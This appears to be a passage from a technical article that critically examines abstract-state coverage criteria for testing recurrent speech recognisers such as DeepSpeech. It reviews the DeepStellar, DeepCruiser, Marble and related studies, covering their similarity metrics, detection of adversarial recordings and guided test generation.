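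The length of the profile limits the number of abstract transitions in the same way. The 193,284 clips that Du and colleagues used for profiling contain about 43.5 million steps, at 225 steps each. At (6, 40), these steps produced 38.3 million distinct transitions. Only about 5.2 million steps repeated an earlier transition, so at least 33 million transitions occurred exactly once. To cover one of these, a test must closely match a particular moment in one training recording. BTCov then mostly measures whether the test suite contains near-copies of the training data.

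### How similar are two traces?

Coverage scores alone do not reveal which grid is best. Du and colleagues therefore also measured whether each grid separates inputs that the network treats differently. They do this with the ratios that gave 0.71 and 0.64 for the recordings about science and literature, which compare the abstract states or transitions that two inputs $x$ and $y$ share with those found in either one:

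$$\text{STSim}(x, y) = \frac{|\hat{S}_x \cap \hat{S}_y|}{|\hat{S}_x \cup \hat{S}_y|}, \qquad \text{TTSim}(x, y) = \frac{|\hat{\delta}_x \cap \hat{\delta}_y|}{|\hat{\delta}_x \cup \hat{\delta}_y|}.$$

The state-based similarity, STSim, and the transition-based one, TTSim, are Jaccard indices, which equal 1 minus the Jaccard distance.

In the worked example, the state similarity of T1 and T2 falls from 1 with two intervals per axis to 3/5 with four and 1/7 with eight. Their transition similarity falls from 2/3 to 1/5 and then to 0. A useful grid has to lie between a very coarse one, on which all inputs look alike, and a very fine one, on which every input looks different, even those that the network handles in the same way.

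Du and colleagues made 10,000 altered versions of the 100 speech clips by changing the speed or volume, filtering out high or low frequencies, or adding noise. For each altered clip and its original, they measured the similarity of the traces and the number of word changes needed to turn one transcript into the other. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two measures. A correlation of −1 would mean that the transcripts always differed more when the traces were less similar, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

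The next table lists these correlations for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, along with the results of a second experiment on detecting adversarial recordings.

| $(k, m)$ | Correlation, states | Correlation, transitions | Detection, states | Detection, transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | −0.25 | −0.28 | 49.78% | 67.67% |
| (2, 20) | −0.35 | −0.38 | 80.90% | 81.24% |
| (2, 80) | −0.30 | −0.16 | 70.25% | 50.00% |
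| (3, 5) | −0.34 | −0.38 | 69.41% | 85.40% |
| (3, 10) | −0.39 | −0.39 | 89.26% | 85.19% |
| (3, 20) | −0.38 | −0.34 | 85.25% | 50.00% |
| (3, 40) | −0.31 | −0.15 | 50.49% | 50.00% |
| (3, 80) | −0.23 | −0.09 | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| (6, 10) | −0.54 | −0.47 | 75.82% | 50.00% |
| (6, 20) | −0.40 | −0.24 | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| (6, 40) | −0.06 | −0.06 | 50.00% | 50.00% |

The state correlation is strongest at (6, 10) and almost disappears at (6, 40). For DeepSpeech 0.3.0, it is also strongest at (6, 10), at −0.62, but is still −0.40 at (6, 40).

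The (6, 10) grid has more states than (3, 40) and fewer than (3, 80), yet its correlation is much stronger than for either, so the number of abstract states does not explain the pattern by itself. The three extra principal components seem to carry information about the transcript that finer intervals on the first three cannot recover. A tester limited to a certain number of states may therefore do better with more components and wider intervals.

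The correlations do not prove that the abstract states capture what matters for the transcript. Loud noise changes both the trace and the transcript more than faint noise does, so almost any measure of change in the network would correlate with transcript errors. A stricter experiment would test whether, among alterations of equal strength, those that caused errors also changed the trace more.

For the digit networks, Du and colleagues compared 10,000 slightly altered images that the network still classified correctly with 10,000 adversarial ones. They used the Mann–Whitney U test. Its statistic takes every pair of one image from each group and counts those in which the correctly classified image is more similar to its original than the adversarial image is to its own. The state-based statistic was highest at (3, 5) for both networks, which suggests that a coarser grid suits them. The size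 of the statistic is hard to interpret because two groups of 10,000 form 100 million pairs, but the published values run from 182 to 311 million. The groups must therefore have been larger than described.

### Detecting adversarial recordings

To detect adversarial recordings, Du and colleagues compared each recording with a clean reading of its transcript. An adversarial recording still sounds like the original sentence, so its trace should differ from that of a voice speaking the target command. They produced the clean readings with Google's text-to-speech software and trained a classifier on the similarities between the recordings and the readings. They used 800 ordinary and 800 adversarial recordings for training and 300 of each for testing, with different target commands in the two sets.

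The AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. State similarity reached 89.26% at (3, 10) but was no better than guessing on the finest grids. A detector that rates every recording the same scores exactly 50.00%. This probably happened because a human voice and a synthetic one almost never visit the same tiny cells, even when they say the same words.

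The best granularity for a network depends on the task. Detection works best with a coarser grid than predicting transcript changes does. The correlation experiment compared two versions of the same recording, whereas the detector has to recognise the same words in different voices, so it needs cells wide enough that differences between speakers have little effect.

The detector may also work partly by detecting a mismatch in length. The commands are probably shorter than most of the original sentences, so an adversarial recording often lasts too long for its transcript, and its trace visits many states that a short reading of the command does not. Du and colleagues did not compare their detector with one that uses only the lengths of the recording and the transcript.

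On MNIST-LSTM, by contrast, state similarity detected attacks best at (3, 80), a much finer grid, with AUROCs of 93% to 97% for three kinds of attack, and its AUROCs stayed at or above 78% even at (6, 40). The blank rows at the top of most images may explain this, because they produce identical hidden states, which fall in the same abstract state even on the finest grid. Attacks that alter pixels across the whole image change these rows, so the traces differ from the start. If so, the fine grid detects background noise rather than a change in how the network processes the digit.

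### Does a finer grid make coverage more sensitive?

Du and colleagues conclude from their coverage experiment that the criteria "are more sensitive with finer-grained abstraction". Sensitivity here means the proportional increase in a score when the tester adds adversarial samples to the original inputs. The similarity results, where the finest grids did badly, seem to conflict with this conclusion because they measured something different.

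Proportional increases tend to be larger on fine grids, whatever inputs the tester adds. On a coarse grid, the original inputs already cover most states, so added inputs can cover few new ones. On a very fine grid, almost every step covers a new state, so adding 1,100 recordings to 100 originals could raise the score by up to 1,100% just because the added recordings contain eleven times as many steps. The largest increase in BSCov that Du and colleagues report, 718% at (6, 20), is below this 1,100% limit. The 12-hour searches in *DeepCruiser* also produced larger proportional gains on finer grids.

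A measure can thus react strongly to adversarial samples without distinguishing them from other new inputs, because it may react just as strongly to those.

For the coverage experiment, Du and colleagues chose three grids per network from those with the best similarity results, which also left out the grids on which similarity failed most clearly. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1 they used (3, 10), (6, 10) and (6, 20). Their conclusion therefore concerns grids already known to separate inputs to some extent, and does not justify making the partition as fine as possible.

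### Refining the partition towards a target

Someone who knows the process that generated the data can check a partition against it directly. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) does this for transformers, which have no recurrent state, by comparing a coarse abstraction with known random dynamics. A tester of a speech recogniser doesn't know the generating process, but can choose a quantity that the abstract states should predict and refine the partition until they predict it well.

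*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020), by the same researchers as *DeepStellar*, estimates a network's robustness at each word of a text, meaning how likely the output is to stay the same if a synonym replaces that word. Testing many synonyms for every new text would take too long, so *Marble* stores average results for each abstract state. This works only if the hidden states within an abstract state respond similarly to the same change.

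Their algorithm starts with one abstract state that contains everything, and splits it as needed:

1. Run the network on the training texts, save the hidden states and reduce them with PCA.
2. At every step, replace the current word with randomly chosen synonyms and record how often each output follows.
3. For each abstract state and group of synonyms, average these output frequencies and compute the mean squared distance of the individual results from the average.
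4. If the error exceeds a threshold, use k-means to divide the results into two clusters.
5. Train a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups, to predict from a hidden state which cluster its result belongs to. The boundary splits the abstract state in two.
6. Rebuild the model and repeat until no error exceeds the threshold.

In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a network judges film reviews, and one abstract state contains three hidden states. When synonyms replace the next word, the output is positive in 2/3 of cases for each of two hidden states and in 1/3 of cases for the third. The average of these three proportions is 5/9, and the mean squared error, summed over the positive and negative outputs, is 4/81, or about 0.049. This exceeds the threshold of 1/27, or about 0.037, so the algorithm separates the third hidden state from the other two, and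 the error in both parts becomes zero.

K-means here groups the network's responses, not its hidden states. Two nearby hidden states can therefore fall into different abstract states if the network responds differently in each, and a large region of hidden states can remain a single abstract state if the responses are the same throughout.

Du and colleagues compared the method with one that splits states at random but is otherwise identical. The table gives averages over three settings for LSTMs trained on news titles, Wikipedia comments and film reviews. A missed transition is one that occurs in the test data but not in the model built from training data.

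| Texts | States, guided splits | States, random splits | Missed, guided | Missed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 823 | 2,264 | 39.9% | 54.2% |
| Wikipedia comments | 2,211 | 9,267 | 11.1% | 20.2% |
| Film reviews | 8,460 | 48,021 | 21.3% | 45.2% |

The guided splits reached the target with about a sixth to a third as many states, and the resulting models missed fewer transitions. Refinement took longer, at 40 minutes instead of 13 for the film reviews.

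The partition also predicted where the network was vulnerable. In 42 news titles, swapping the word with the lowest estimated robustness for a random synonym changed the network's answer 20.1% of the time, compared with 11.7% for a randomly chosen word and 4.2% for the word with the highest estimate. The differences went in the same direction for Wikipedia comments and film reviews.

Stricter thresholds produced more states and more missed transitions. For film reviews, tightening the threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 increased the number of states from 3,541 to 13,494 and the share of missed transitions from 16.8% to 25.2%. These were ordinary test reviews, so the rise came from the finer partition. A tester who treats every new transition as suspicious would get more false alarms with a finer partition.

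The thresholds do not match the published formula. With only two possible outputs, as for the comments and film reviews, the mean squared error cannot exceed 0.5, so thresholds of 0.6 and 1.0 should never cause a split. However, the models built with them have hundreds or thousands of states. The program probably used a different scale, and anyone repeating the method would have to find a suitable threshold by experiment.

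Du and colleagues did not use *Marble*'s refined partition to measure coverage. It would be attractive for that purpose because covering another abstract state would usually mean reaching a region where the network responds differently. Golshanrad and Faghih also use a target, choosing the number of clusters by how well final states separate inputs by label, but *Marble*'s target applies at every step.

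To adapt the method to coverage, the tester would need a suitable way to alter each slice of sound, and Du and colleagues left speech recognition for future work. Like ordinary k-means, the method also lacks unvisited cells that could reveal unfamiliar behaviour.

### What a coverage figure needs beside it

Guo and colleagues mark most of the coverage criteria in their survey as dependent on settings that the tester chooses. For abstract-state and transition coverage, a percentage means little without the following information:

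- The partition: $k$ and $m$ for a grid, or the number of clusters and the rule for assigning test vectors to them. The numbers of abstract states and transitions found in training should accompany these settings, because they are the denominators of BSCov and BTCov.
- The profiling data: which inputs the tester ran, how many there were, and how many steps they contained.
- The PCA basis: which hidden states determined the components, and which values set the bounds of each axis.
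- The layer and vector: which recurrent layer the states came from, whether the tester saved an LSTM's output or its memory, and whether the states combine two reading directions.
- The length of the test suite in time steps, which determines the highest score it could reach.

Studies can easily misreport the data used for profiling. *DeepCruiser* describes its profile as a random 20% of the training data, while *DeepStellar* describes one of 193,284 Common Voice clips. Both report exactly 3,291 abstract states for DeepSpeech 0.3.0 at (3, 20), which would be very unlikely with different data. The 44 million hidden states in *DeepCruiser* also come to about 227 for each of those clips, close to the number expected for a Common Voice recording of average length. The two studies probably used the same profile, in which case at least one description is inaccurate.

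The counts for the digit networks raise a similar doubt. Moving from (6, 20) to (6, 40) creates 64 times as many possible cells, but increases the GRU's transitions only from 209,887 to 223,505. The finer grid therefore separates nearly all the steps that differ. Even if ten of the 28 steps were the same for every image, 60,000 images would produce more than a million different steps. A total near 225,000 is about what 10,000 images would produce, so the profile may have been built from far fewer images than Du and colleagues state.

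Full reporting lets testers compare test suites on the same abstract model, but not percentages between networks. The (3, 10) grid has 595 visited states for one version of DeepSpeech and 533 for the other, and its axes describe different hidden states in each. Within one model, a score is easier to judge if the tester also scores ordinary recordings with the same total number of steps as the test suite. If a new suite covers no more states than the recordings, its extra coverage over a smaller suite comes from its length.

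## Generating tests for speech recognition

A coverage score can also guide the search for new tests. In *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues altered recordings at random, ran DeepSpeech 0.3.0 on the results, and kept altering those that took the network into new abstract states.

### The feedback loop

The search starts with a queue of seeds, which are recordings that the network transcribes correctly. A program then repeats these steps until time runs out:

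1. Take a recording from the queue.
2. Choose a change at random, such as added noise, and a random strength for it.
3. Apply the change, run the network on the new recording, and note the transcript and the trace.
4. If the word error rate exceeds a threshold, save the new recording as a failed test.
5. If it doesn't, and the trace reaches an abstract state that nothing in the queue has reached, add the new recording to the queue.

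Step 5 comes from ordinary software testing, where it works well because an input that causes no crash can still be partial progress towards one. Suppose a program crashes only on files that start with four particular bytes, and it checks these bytes one after another. A random file has a one in 4.3 billion chance of getting all four right. A tool that keeps every file that passes one more check can find the bytes one at a time, in roughly a thousand tries if it always changes the right byte.

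A speech recogniser has no such series of checks. A recording that reaches a new abstract state may be no closer to causing an error than the seed was, so experiments are needed to show whether the loop helps find errors.

Coverage affects only which correctly transcribed recordings the program alters again. The program never alters a failed recording further. It saves every failure, whether or not the recording reaches a new state, so the saved failures may be near-copies of one another.

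Du and colleagues do not give the threshold in step 4. If it were a word error rate (WER) of 20%, a transcript with one wrong word in ten would pass as correct, even if that word were a name or a number. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested speech recognisers on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. Two current recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3, both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87% of the values and Parakeet 79%. A loop with a 20% threshold could therefore return many recordings to the queue as correct even though their phone numbers were transcribed wrongly.

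### Changes that should leave the transcript alone

Step 4 requires the correct transcript of a recording that the program has only just made. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in 1998, avoids this requirement by comparing the outputs for two related inputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still check that a program gives the same sine for 1 and for $\pi - 1$. Rules of this kind are called metamorphic relations. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) describes the technique as widely used to test software when there is no correct output to compare with.

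The relation for speech is

$$R(t(a)) = R(a),$$

where $a$ is a recording, $R(a)$ is its transcript, and $t$ is a slight change in volume, speed, pitch or noise. Since the seeds have a word error rate of zero, $R(a)$ is also the correct transcript, and any difference from it is an error.

Du and colleagues used eight changes:

| Group | Change | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Change volume | makes the whole recording louder or quieter |
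| Volume | Low-pass filter | weakens frequencies above a random cutoff |
| Volume | High-pass filter | weakens frequencies below a random cutoff |
| Speed | Change speed | speeds the recording up or slows it down |
| Speed | Shift pitch | raises or lowers the voice |
| Clearness | Add white noise | adds a steady hiss |
| Unaffected | Compress dynamic range | brings loud and quiet sounds closer together |
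| Unaffected | Trim | removes silence at the start and end |

Their list of groups also includes a ninth change under clearness, extracting the harmonic part of the sound, but they don't describe it.

One slight change rarely stops a listener from understanding a sentence, but several together can. Du and colleagues therefore alter volume, speed and clearness at most once each between a seed and any recording derived from it. For example, a recording that has gone through the low-pass filter can't also go through the high-pass filter, because the two together might leave only a narrow band of sound. Each of the two changes in the last group can also occur once, provided that volume, speed and clearness have not all been altered already. This allows 95 combinations of changes, ignoring their order and strength, with at most five changes in each.

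The rule also limits how much coverage can help, because the program must stop working on a recording after at most five changes, however many new states it has reached. A tool that tests ordinary software can build on partial progress for thousands of rounds.

An altered recording should keep the same transcript only if a person still hears the same words. Du and colleagues kept the changes mild as a precaution and checked by hand that the 100 seed recordings were clear, but they report no listening test of the altered recordings. They acknowledge that some failures may be false alarms.

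*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) shows how badly a test generator can do without such a check. One of the methods it compares blends a spoken sentence with random noise until the transcript changes. This method changed the transcript for 99% of the sentences tested on Whisper tiny, the smallest version of OpenAI's recogniser. But ten listeners gave a sample of these recordings an average of 1.24 out of 5 for sound quality and 1.33 for how much sense they made, compared with 4.92 and 4.01 for unaltered speech. A person would therefore not do much better than the recogniser on such recordings.

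### Which part of the recogniser coverage measures

A recogniser like DeepSpeech has three parts. The first cuts the sound into short slices and reduces each one to a few numbers that summarise how its energy is spread over the frequencies. The second, a neural network, turns these numbers into probabilities for each letter at each step. The third, a language model, uses statistics about common words and phrases to correct the spelling and choose the final text.

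Developers can train the network on recordings and their transcripts alone, without marking when each letter occurs. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) makes this possible by adding up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the letters over the time steps.

Coverage measures only the hidden states of the recurrent layer. Baidu's Deep Speech design, which Mozilla followed, places three non-recurrent layers before this layer and another after it. In Mozilla's version 0.3.0, the recurrent layer is an LSTM with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 units. It has about 33.6 million parameters, or 71% of the network's total. Du and colleagues therefore measure the largest part of the network, but errors can also arise before or after it.

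The language model can break the link between traces and errors. It may repair a word that the network misspelled, so that an unusual trace leads to a correct transcript, or replace a rare surname that the network spelled correctly with a common word, so that an ordinary trace leads to an error. Du and colleagues describe the word error rate as that of "the transcripts from RNN", which leaves unclear whether the language model had already corrected them.

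Feature extraction can also remove much of a change before it reaches the recurrent layer. Doubling the amplitude of a recording adds the same constant to the logarithm of the energy in every frequency band. DeepSpeech uses mel-frequency cepstral coefficients as features, and the constant shifts only the first coefficient of each slice. A change in volume may therefore alter the trace much less than noise does, although both are easy to hear.

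### Similarity to the seed

Du and colleagues first tested whether the abstract states respond to such slight changes. They made 100 variants of each of 100 test recordings and compared the abstract states visited by each variant with those visited by its original, using the state-based similarity they later named STSim. On a (3, 10) grid, the similarity was at least 0.3 for more than 90% of the 10,000 variants and at least 0.9 for over 5%. On a (3, 100) grid, it was 0.1 or less for more than 85%.

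They conclude that finer grids distinguish inputs better, although the finest one also separates recordings that the recogniser ought to treat alike.

In a second experiment, Du and colleagues examined how similarity relates to errors. They chose 100 recordings with a word error rate of zero and again made 10,000 variants. Variants with more word errors tended to be less similar to their seeds. They call this a strong correlation that becomes more obvious on finer grids, but they show it only in plots and give no correlation coefficient.

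Du and colleagues later reported coefficients for the same network in *DeepStellar* of −0.52 at (3, 10), −0.51 at both (3, 20) and (3, 40), and −0.41 at (3, 80). The relationship is moderate, and with three components it is weakest on the finest grid.

From the correlation, Du and colleagues infer that a search for higher coverage will find more errors. This does not follow, because similarity compares a variant with its own seed, while coverage compares it with everything in the queue. Suppose that the queue holds traces A and C from the worked example, which together visit cells 00, 10, 01, 11 and 21, and that the program makes two variants of A:

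| Recording | Abstract states | Similarity to A | New states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 00, 10, 11, 21 | 1 | – |
| First variant | 00, 01, 11, 21 | 3/5 | none |
| Second variant | 00, 10, 11, 21, 33 | 4/5 | 33 |

The first variant is less like its seed, which Du and colleagues' evidence suggests makes an error more likely, but it covers nothing new because C has already visited cell 01. If the recogniser transcribed both variants correctly, the program would discard the first and keep the second. With 100 seeds in the queue, many variants could likewise differ more from their seeds but cover nothing new.

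### Twelve hours of guided search

Du and colleagues then ran the loop for 12 hours on each of four grids, starting from 100 seeds.

| $(k, m)$ | Abstract states | BSCov of the seeds | BSCov after 12 hours | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 10) | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% | 17.1 | 65.5% |
| (3, 20) | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% | 20.4 | 101.5% |
| (3, 50) | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% | 23.9 | 194.3% |
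| (3, 100) | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% | 22.9 | 416.4% |

(*DeepStellar* gives 533 states for the first grid instead of 553, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

*DeepCruiser* presents the relative gains as a sign that the search works better on finer grids. The relative gain at (3, 100) is over six times the gain at (3, 10), but mostly because the seeds start from a much lower score at (3, 100). The gain in percentage points is only a third larger.

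Some of the gain must also come from having more audio. A BSCov of 28.4% at (3, 100) is about 74,700 abstract states, and reaching that many takes at least 25 minutes of audio. The 100 seeds would total only about seven and a half minutes if they were of average length for Common Voice.

*DeepCruiser* does not show what coverage guidance added, because Du and colleagues did not run a comparison search that ignored coverage when choosing which recordings to alter again but kept the same seeds, changes and running time. *DeepStellar* compares guided with random generation, but only on images of handwritten digits. For speech, Du and colleagues tried only basic state coverage as a guide.

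*DeepCruiser* doesn't report how many recordings the searches produced or how many failed. Du and colleagues give the average word error rate of the generated recordings as evidence that the loop finds errors. The rate was higher on finer grids, which they attribute to the larger number of states the tests cover.

The design of the loop suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a fine grid produces recordings with more changes. On a fine grid, nearly every correctly transcribed variant reaches a new state and joins the queue, so the program often adds a second or third change to a recording. On a coarse grid, few variants join the queue, so most new recordings are only one change away from a seed. Recordings with more changes are more distorted and should produce more errors, whichever states they visit. Comparing only recordings with the same number of changes would separate the two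 explanations.

### A comparison with random noise

*RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the missing comparison. It used DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and two other coverage measures. Hidden state coverage is the share of entries in the output vectors that are the largest in their vector. Cell state coverage divides the range of an LSTM's memory values, after $\tanh$, into five sections and measures the share of entries in each. Neither measure divides the hidden states into abstract states.

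They altered 20 Common Voice clips in several ways. To raise coverage, they used gradients to find small changes to the sound that brought selected entries closer to being covered. They compared this method with random noise and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack that directly pushes the network towards wrong answers.

| How they altered the clips | Altered clips with a worse transcript | Average errors |
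|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 5.50 |
| Random noise | 41% | 5.35 |
| Neuron coverage | 10% | 5.45 |
| Hidden state coverage | 40% | 5.65 |
| Cell state coverage | 55% | 5.35 |
| FGSM | 90% | 6.65 |
| FGSM with hidden state coverage | 90% | 6.75 |
| FGSM with cell state coverage | 90% | 6.80 |

The last column, which *RNN-Test* labels as word error rate, probably shows the average number of errors per clip. Nearly all the values are multiples of 0.05, which is what averaging whole numbers over 20 clips would produce.

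Both state measures did better than neuron coverage, but hidden state coverage was no better than random noise at making transcripts worse. Cell state coverage made more transcripts worse, yet the average number of errors per clip was slightly lower than for the original clips. Adding cell state coverage to FGSM raised the average by 0.15, or three errors in total across the 20 clips.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues got their strongest results by combining coverage with a second aim, making each hidden state inconsistent with the one before it. This made every transcript worse, but it is hard to tell how much coverage contributed. They conclude that higher coverage does not indicate more successful attacks or more word errors on DeepSpeech. Twenty clips are too few to settle this, and a grid of abstract states might do better, but nobody had shown that it does for speech.

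### Networks that read in both directions

DeepSpeech 0.1.1 raises a further problem for traces, because it is bidirectional. Its two LSTMs follow the equations

$$\overrightarrow{s}_{i+1} = F(\overrightarrow{s}_i, x_i), \qquad \overleftarrow{s}_i = G(\overleftarrow{s}_{i+1}, x_i).$$

The first LSTM reads forwards and the second backwards. *DeepStellar* joins their states into one vector at each step and reads the resulting trace from left to right.

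The network computes half of the vector in the opposite order, so an abstract transition from one step to the next is not a transition that the network makes. The joined vector also doesn't follow the equation for the recurrent step, since the network doesn't compute $\overleftarrow{s}_{i+1}$ from $\overleftarrow{s}_i$.

State coverage still makes sense for a bidirectional network, because it depends only on which state vectors occur. But two recordings that begin with the same words no longer share the start of their traces, because the backward half of the state depends on how the recording ends and can differ from the first step onward. Trimming the silence at the end of a recording can likewise change the state at the beginning.

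The transition probabilities also mean something different in a bidirectional network. A bidirectional state contains information about later sounds, so it may predict the next state much better than a forward state does. A high probability then partly reflects what the backward LSTM has already processed, not how the network responds to new sound.

A tester could avoid these problems by building two abstract models, one for each LSTM, and following each trace in its own direction. This would also stop one LSTM from dominating the principal components, but it would double the number of models and leave out unusual combinations of common forward and backward states. Du and colleagues don't discuss the issue. *DeepCruiser*'s guided search avoided it because version 0.3.0 reads only forwards.

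### Where recurrent layers remain

Mozilla launched DeepSpeech in 2017 and decided about four years later to stop developing it, as VentureBeat reported in *Mozilla winds down DeepSpeech development, announces grant program*. The code has been in a read-only archive since 19 June 2025, and Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* page now describes the project as discontinued.

Current recognisers mostly process sound without recurrent layers. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), in a version updated to March 2026, compares 86 systems. It sorts the open models by encoder, the part that processes the sound, and decoder, the part that produces the text. It has four encoder classes (Conformers, Whisper encoders, self-supervised encoders and custom designs) and none for recurrent encoders.

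Whisper's encoder is a transformer. It relies on self-attention, which computes the output for each moment as a weighted combination of information from other moments, so the network doesn't have to pass a summary from step to step. Conformers add convolution to pick up local patterns in the sound, as *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) explains. A popular variant, the FastConformer, also shortens the input eightfold before the main layers, according to *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025).

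Recurrence survives mainly in transducers, which can transcribe speech while a person is still talking. They account for 8 of the 78 entries in Srivastav and colleagues' count of open models, which counts some hybrids twice. A transducer has an encoder for the sound, a predictor for the text produced so far, and a joiner that combines the two to choose the next piece of text or to move on to the next moment. The original predictor was a recurrent network, and *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (2026) writes its step as

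$$\mathbf{d}_u = d(w_u, \mathbf{d}_{u-1}),$$

where $w_u$ is the latest piece of text and $\mathbf{d}_u$ is the predictor's state after reading it.

Xu, Bataev and colleagues (2026) still pair a FastConformer with an LSTM predictor in *Chunk-wise Attention Transducers for Fast and Accurate Streaming Speech-to-Text*. Their standard transducer has a word error rate of 3.01% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, and their improved version has 2.82%, compared with 11% for DeepSpeech 0.3.0. They also note that predictors without a recurrent state are about as accurate as LSTMs, so even this use of recurrence is optional.

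A tester could divide the predictor's states with a grid, but *DeepCruiser*'s loop would no longer work properly because the predictor reads only text. If an altered recording gets the same transcript as its seed, split into the same pieces, the predictor goes through the same states and the recording adds no coverage. The queue could grow only through recordings whose transcripts have errors below the threshold.

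The cache of a streaming Conformer, which stores earlier results so that the network need not recompute them, could also serve as the hidden state. Xu and colleagues process sound in 960-millisecond chunks of 12 frames and let every frame draw on the six previous chunks. If the cache keeps a vector of 512 numbers for each of the 72 frames in those chunks, in each of the 17 layers, it holds about 627,000 numbers, roughly 300 times as many as the state vector of DeepSpeech 0.3.0. The cache passes from chunk to chunk, so a trace would be well defined, but a few principal components would have to summarise far more numbers.

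### Testing from the outside

Work on internal coverage for speech continued after DeepSpeech. In 2024, Golshanrad and Faghih applied such coverage to small networks that recognise eight spoken words. However, most tools for testing full recognisers now use methods that need only the transcript.

CrossASR generates speech from written sentences, so each sentence serves as the correct transcript. *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?* (2023) describes how it then compares several recognisers, counting a test as a failure only if the recogniser under test gets the sentence wrong and at least one other gets it right. This rule guards against false alarms from badly synthesised speech, but it also misses errors that all the recognisers share.

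CrossASR chooses test sentences with a classifier rather than by coverage. It trains the classifier on earlier results to estimate which texts will cause errors (*Prioritizing Speech Test Cases*, 2023). *CrossASR++* (2021) compared several such estimators, and the best found 10.41% more failures than the worst in the same time. *ASDF* (2023) builds new sentences from ones that have already failed, whereas *DeepCruiser* alters only recordings that the network transcribed correctly.

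Benchmark makers look for untested behaviour by adding speakers. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) reports that the leaderboard added these two accents, a few months after it had added private recordings covering five others.

The search by Wilbrand Peña and colleagues is the closest of these methods to *DeepCruiser*'s loop, but it selects candidates by a different rule. It starts with a text-to-speech model that represents each speech sound as a vector of 512 numbers. It mixes noise into each vector in a proportion specific to that vector, generates the speech, and runs Whisper tiny on it. It scores the result by how many of the original content words appear in the transcript and how close the audio is to the original. It keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both counts, and changes them again.

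This search changed the transcript for 98 of 100 sentences, after an average of about 5,000 runs of the recogniser per sentence. In one case, "a grand season for hikes" became "a grand Caesar for Heiks". Listeners rated the sound quality at 4.81, close to the 4.92 for unaltered speech. But they judged only how clear and coherent the recordings were and did not write down what they heard, so some of the changed words may have sounded wrong to people too.

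Access to the network's internals still makes test generation faster. In the same study, a gradient-based attack on Whisper tiny took 200 runs and 16 seconds per sentence, compared with 222 seconds for the search without that access, and it changed every transcript. Its recordings sounded worse, at 3.73, and it did not measure coverage.

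## Whether higher coverage finds more errors

DeepCruiser's search on speech raised coverage and found errors, but had no unguided search for comparison. In *DeepStellar*, Du and colleagues tested the link between coverage and errors by measuring how much coverage rises when a test suite gains inputs that the network gets wrong, and by comparing guided and unguided searches on handwritten digits.

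### Altered clips and adversarial clips

In the first experiment, Du and colleagues built two larger suites from the 100 correctly transcribed clips for DeepSpeech 0.1.1. One added 1,100 of the slightly altered clips from the similarity experiment, and the other added 1,100 adversarial clips, 11 per original clip, each aimed at a different command. Making the adversarial clips took 12 days on four GPUs, or just over an hour of GPU time per clip. The attack software did not work with version 0.3.0, so the comparison covers only one speech network.

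| $(k, m)$ | Criterion | Seeds | Seeds and altered clips | Seeds and adversarial clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 10) | BSCov | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| (3, 10) | BTCov | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| (6, 10) | BSCov | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| (6, 10) | BTCov | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| (6, 20) | BSCov | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| (6, 20) | BTCov | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Both larger suites have 1,200 clips, so the number of recordings can't explain the difference between them. At (6, 10), the adversarial clips added 21.7 percentage points to BSCov and the altered clips added 12.3. At (3, 10), the altered clips covered two or three more of the 595 states than the adversarial clips did, but the adversarial clips still led on BTCov by about 830 transitions.

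Du and colleagues suggest that the adversarial clips generally scored higher because they had a higher word error rate. The altered clips also caused some errors, so the experiment compares suites with milder errors to suites with more severe ones.

The result shows that severe errors of this kind tend to change the coverage score. This is expected because the network computes its letters from the hidden states, so an attack that replaces the whole transcript has to change those states. It doesn't follow that raising coverage in some other way will find errors.

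The digit networks could have offered a cleaner comparison. On MNIST-LSTM at (3, 10), adding 10,000 adversarial images raised BSCov from 54.6% to 81.8% and BTCov from 15.1% to 60.3%. The 10,000 altered images from the similarity test would have been a good control because the networks still classified all of them correctly, but Du and colleagues left them out of the coverage experiment for that same reason. Without this control, there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from errors and how much from having a hundred times as many images.

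### Six-hour searches on handwritten digits

In their second experiment, Du and colleagues used the (3, 10) grid and 100 images that both digit networks classified correctly. They altered the images for six hours with each of four methods, repeated each run five times, and averaged the results. Two methods kept correctly classified images that reached new abstract states or made new transitions. The third ignored coverage, and the fourth used DeepTest, which follows neuron coverage in the unrolled network.

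| Network | Search | BSCov | BTCov | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-LSTM | State guidance | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| MNIST-LSTM | Transition guidance | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| MNIST-LSTM | Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| MNIST-LSTM | DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |
| MNIST-GRU | State guidance | 95.9% | 42.8% | 69,777 |
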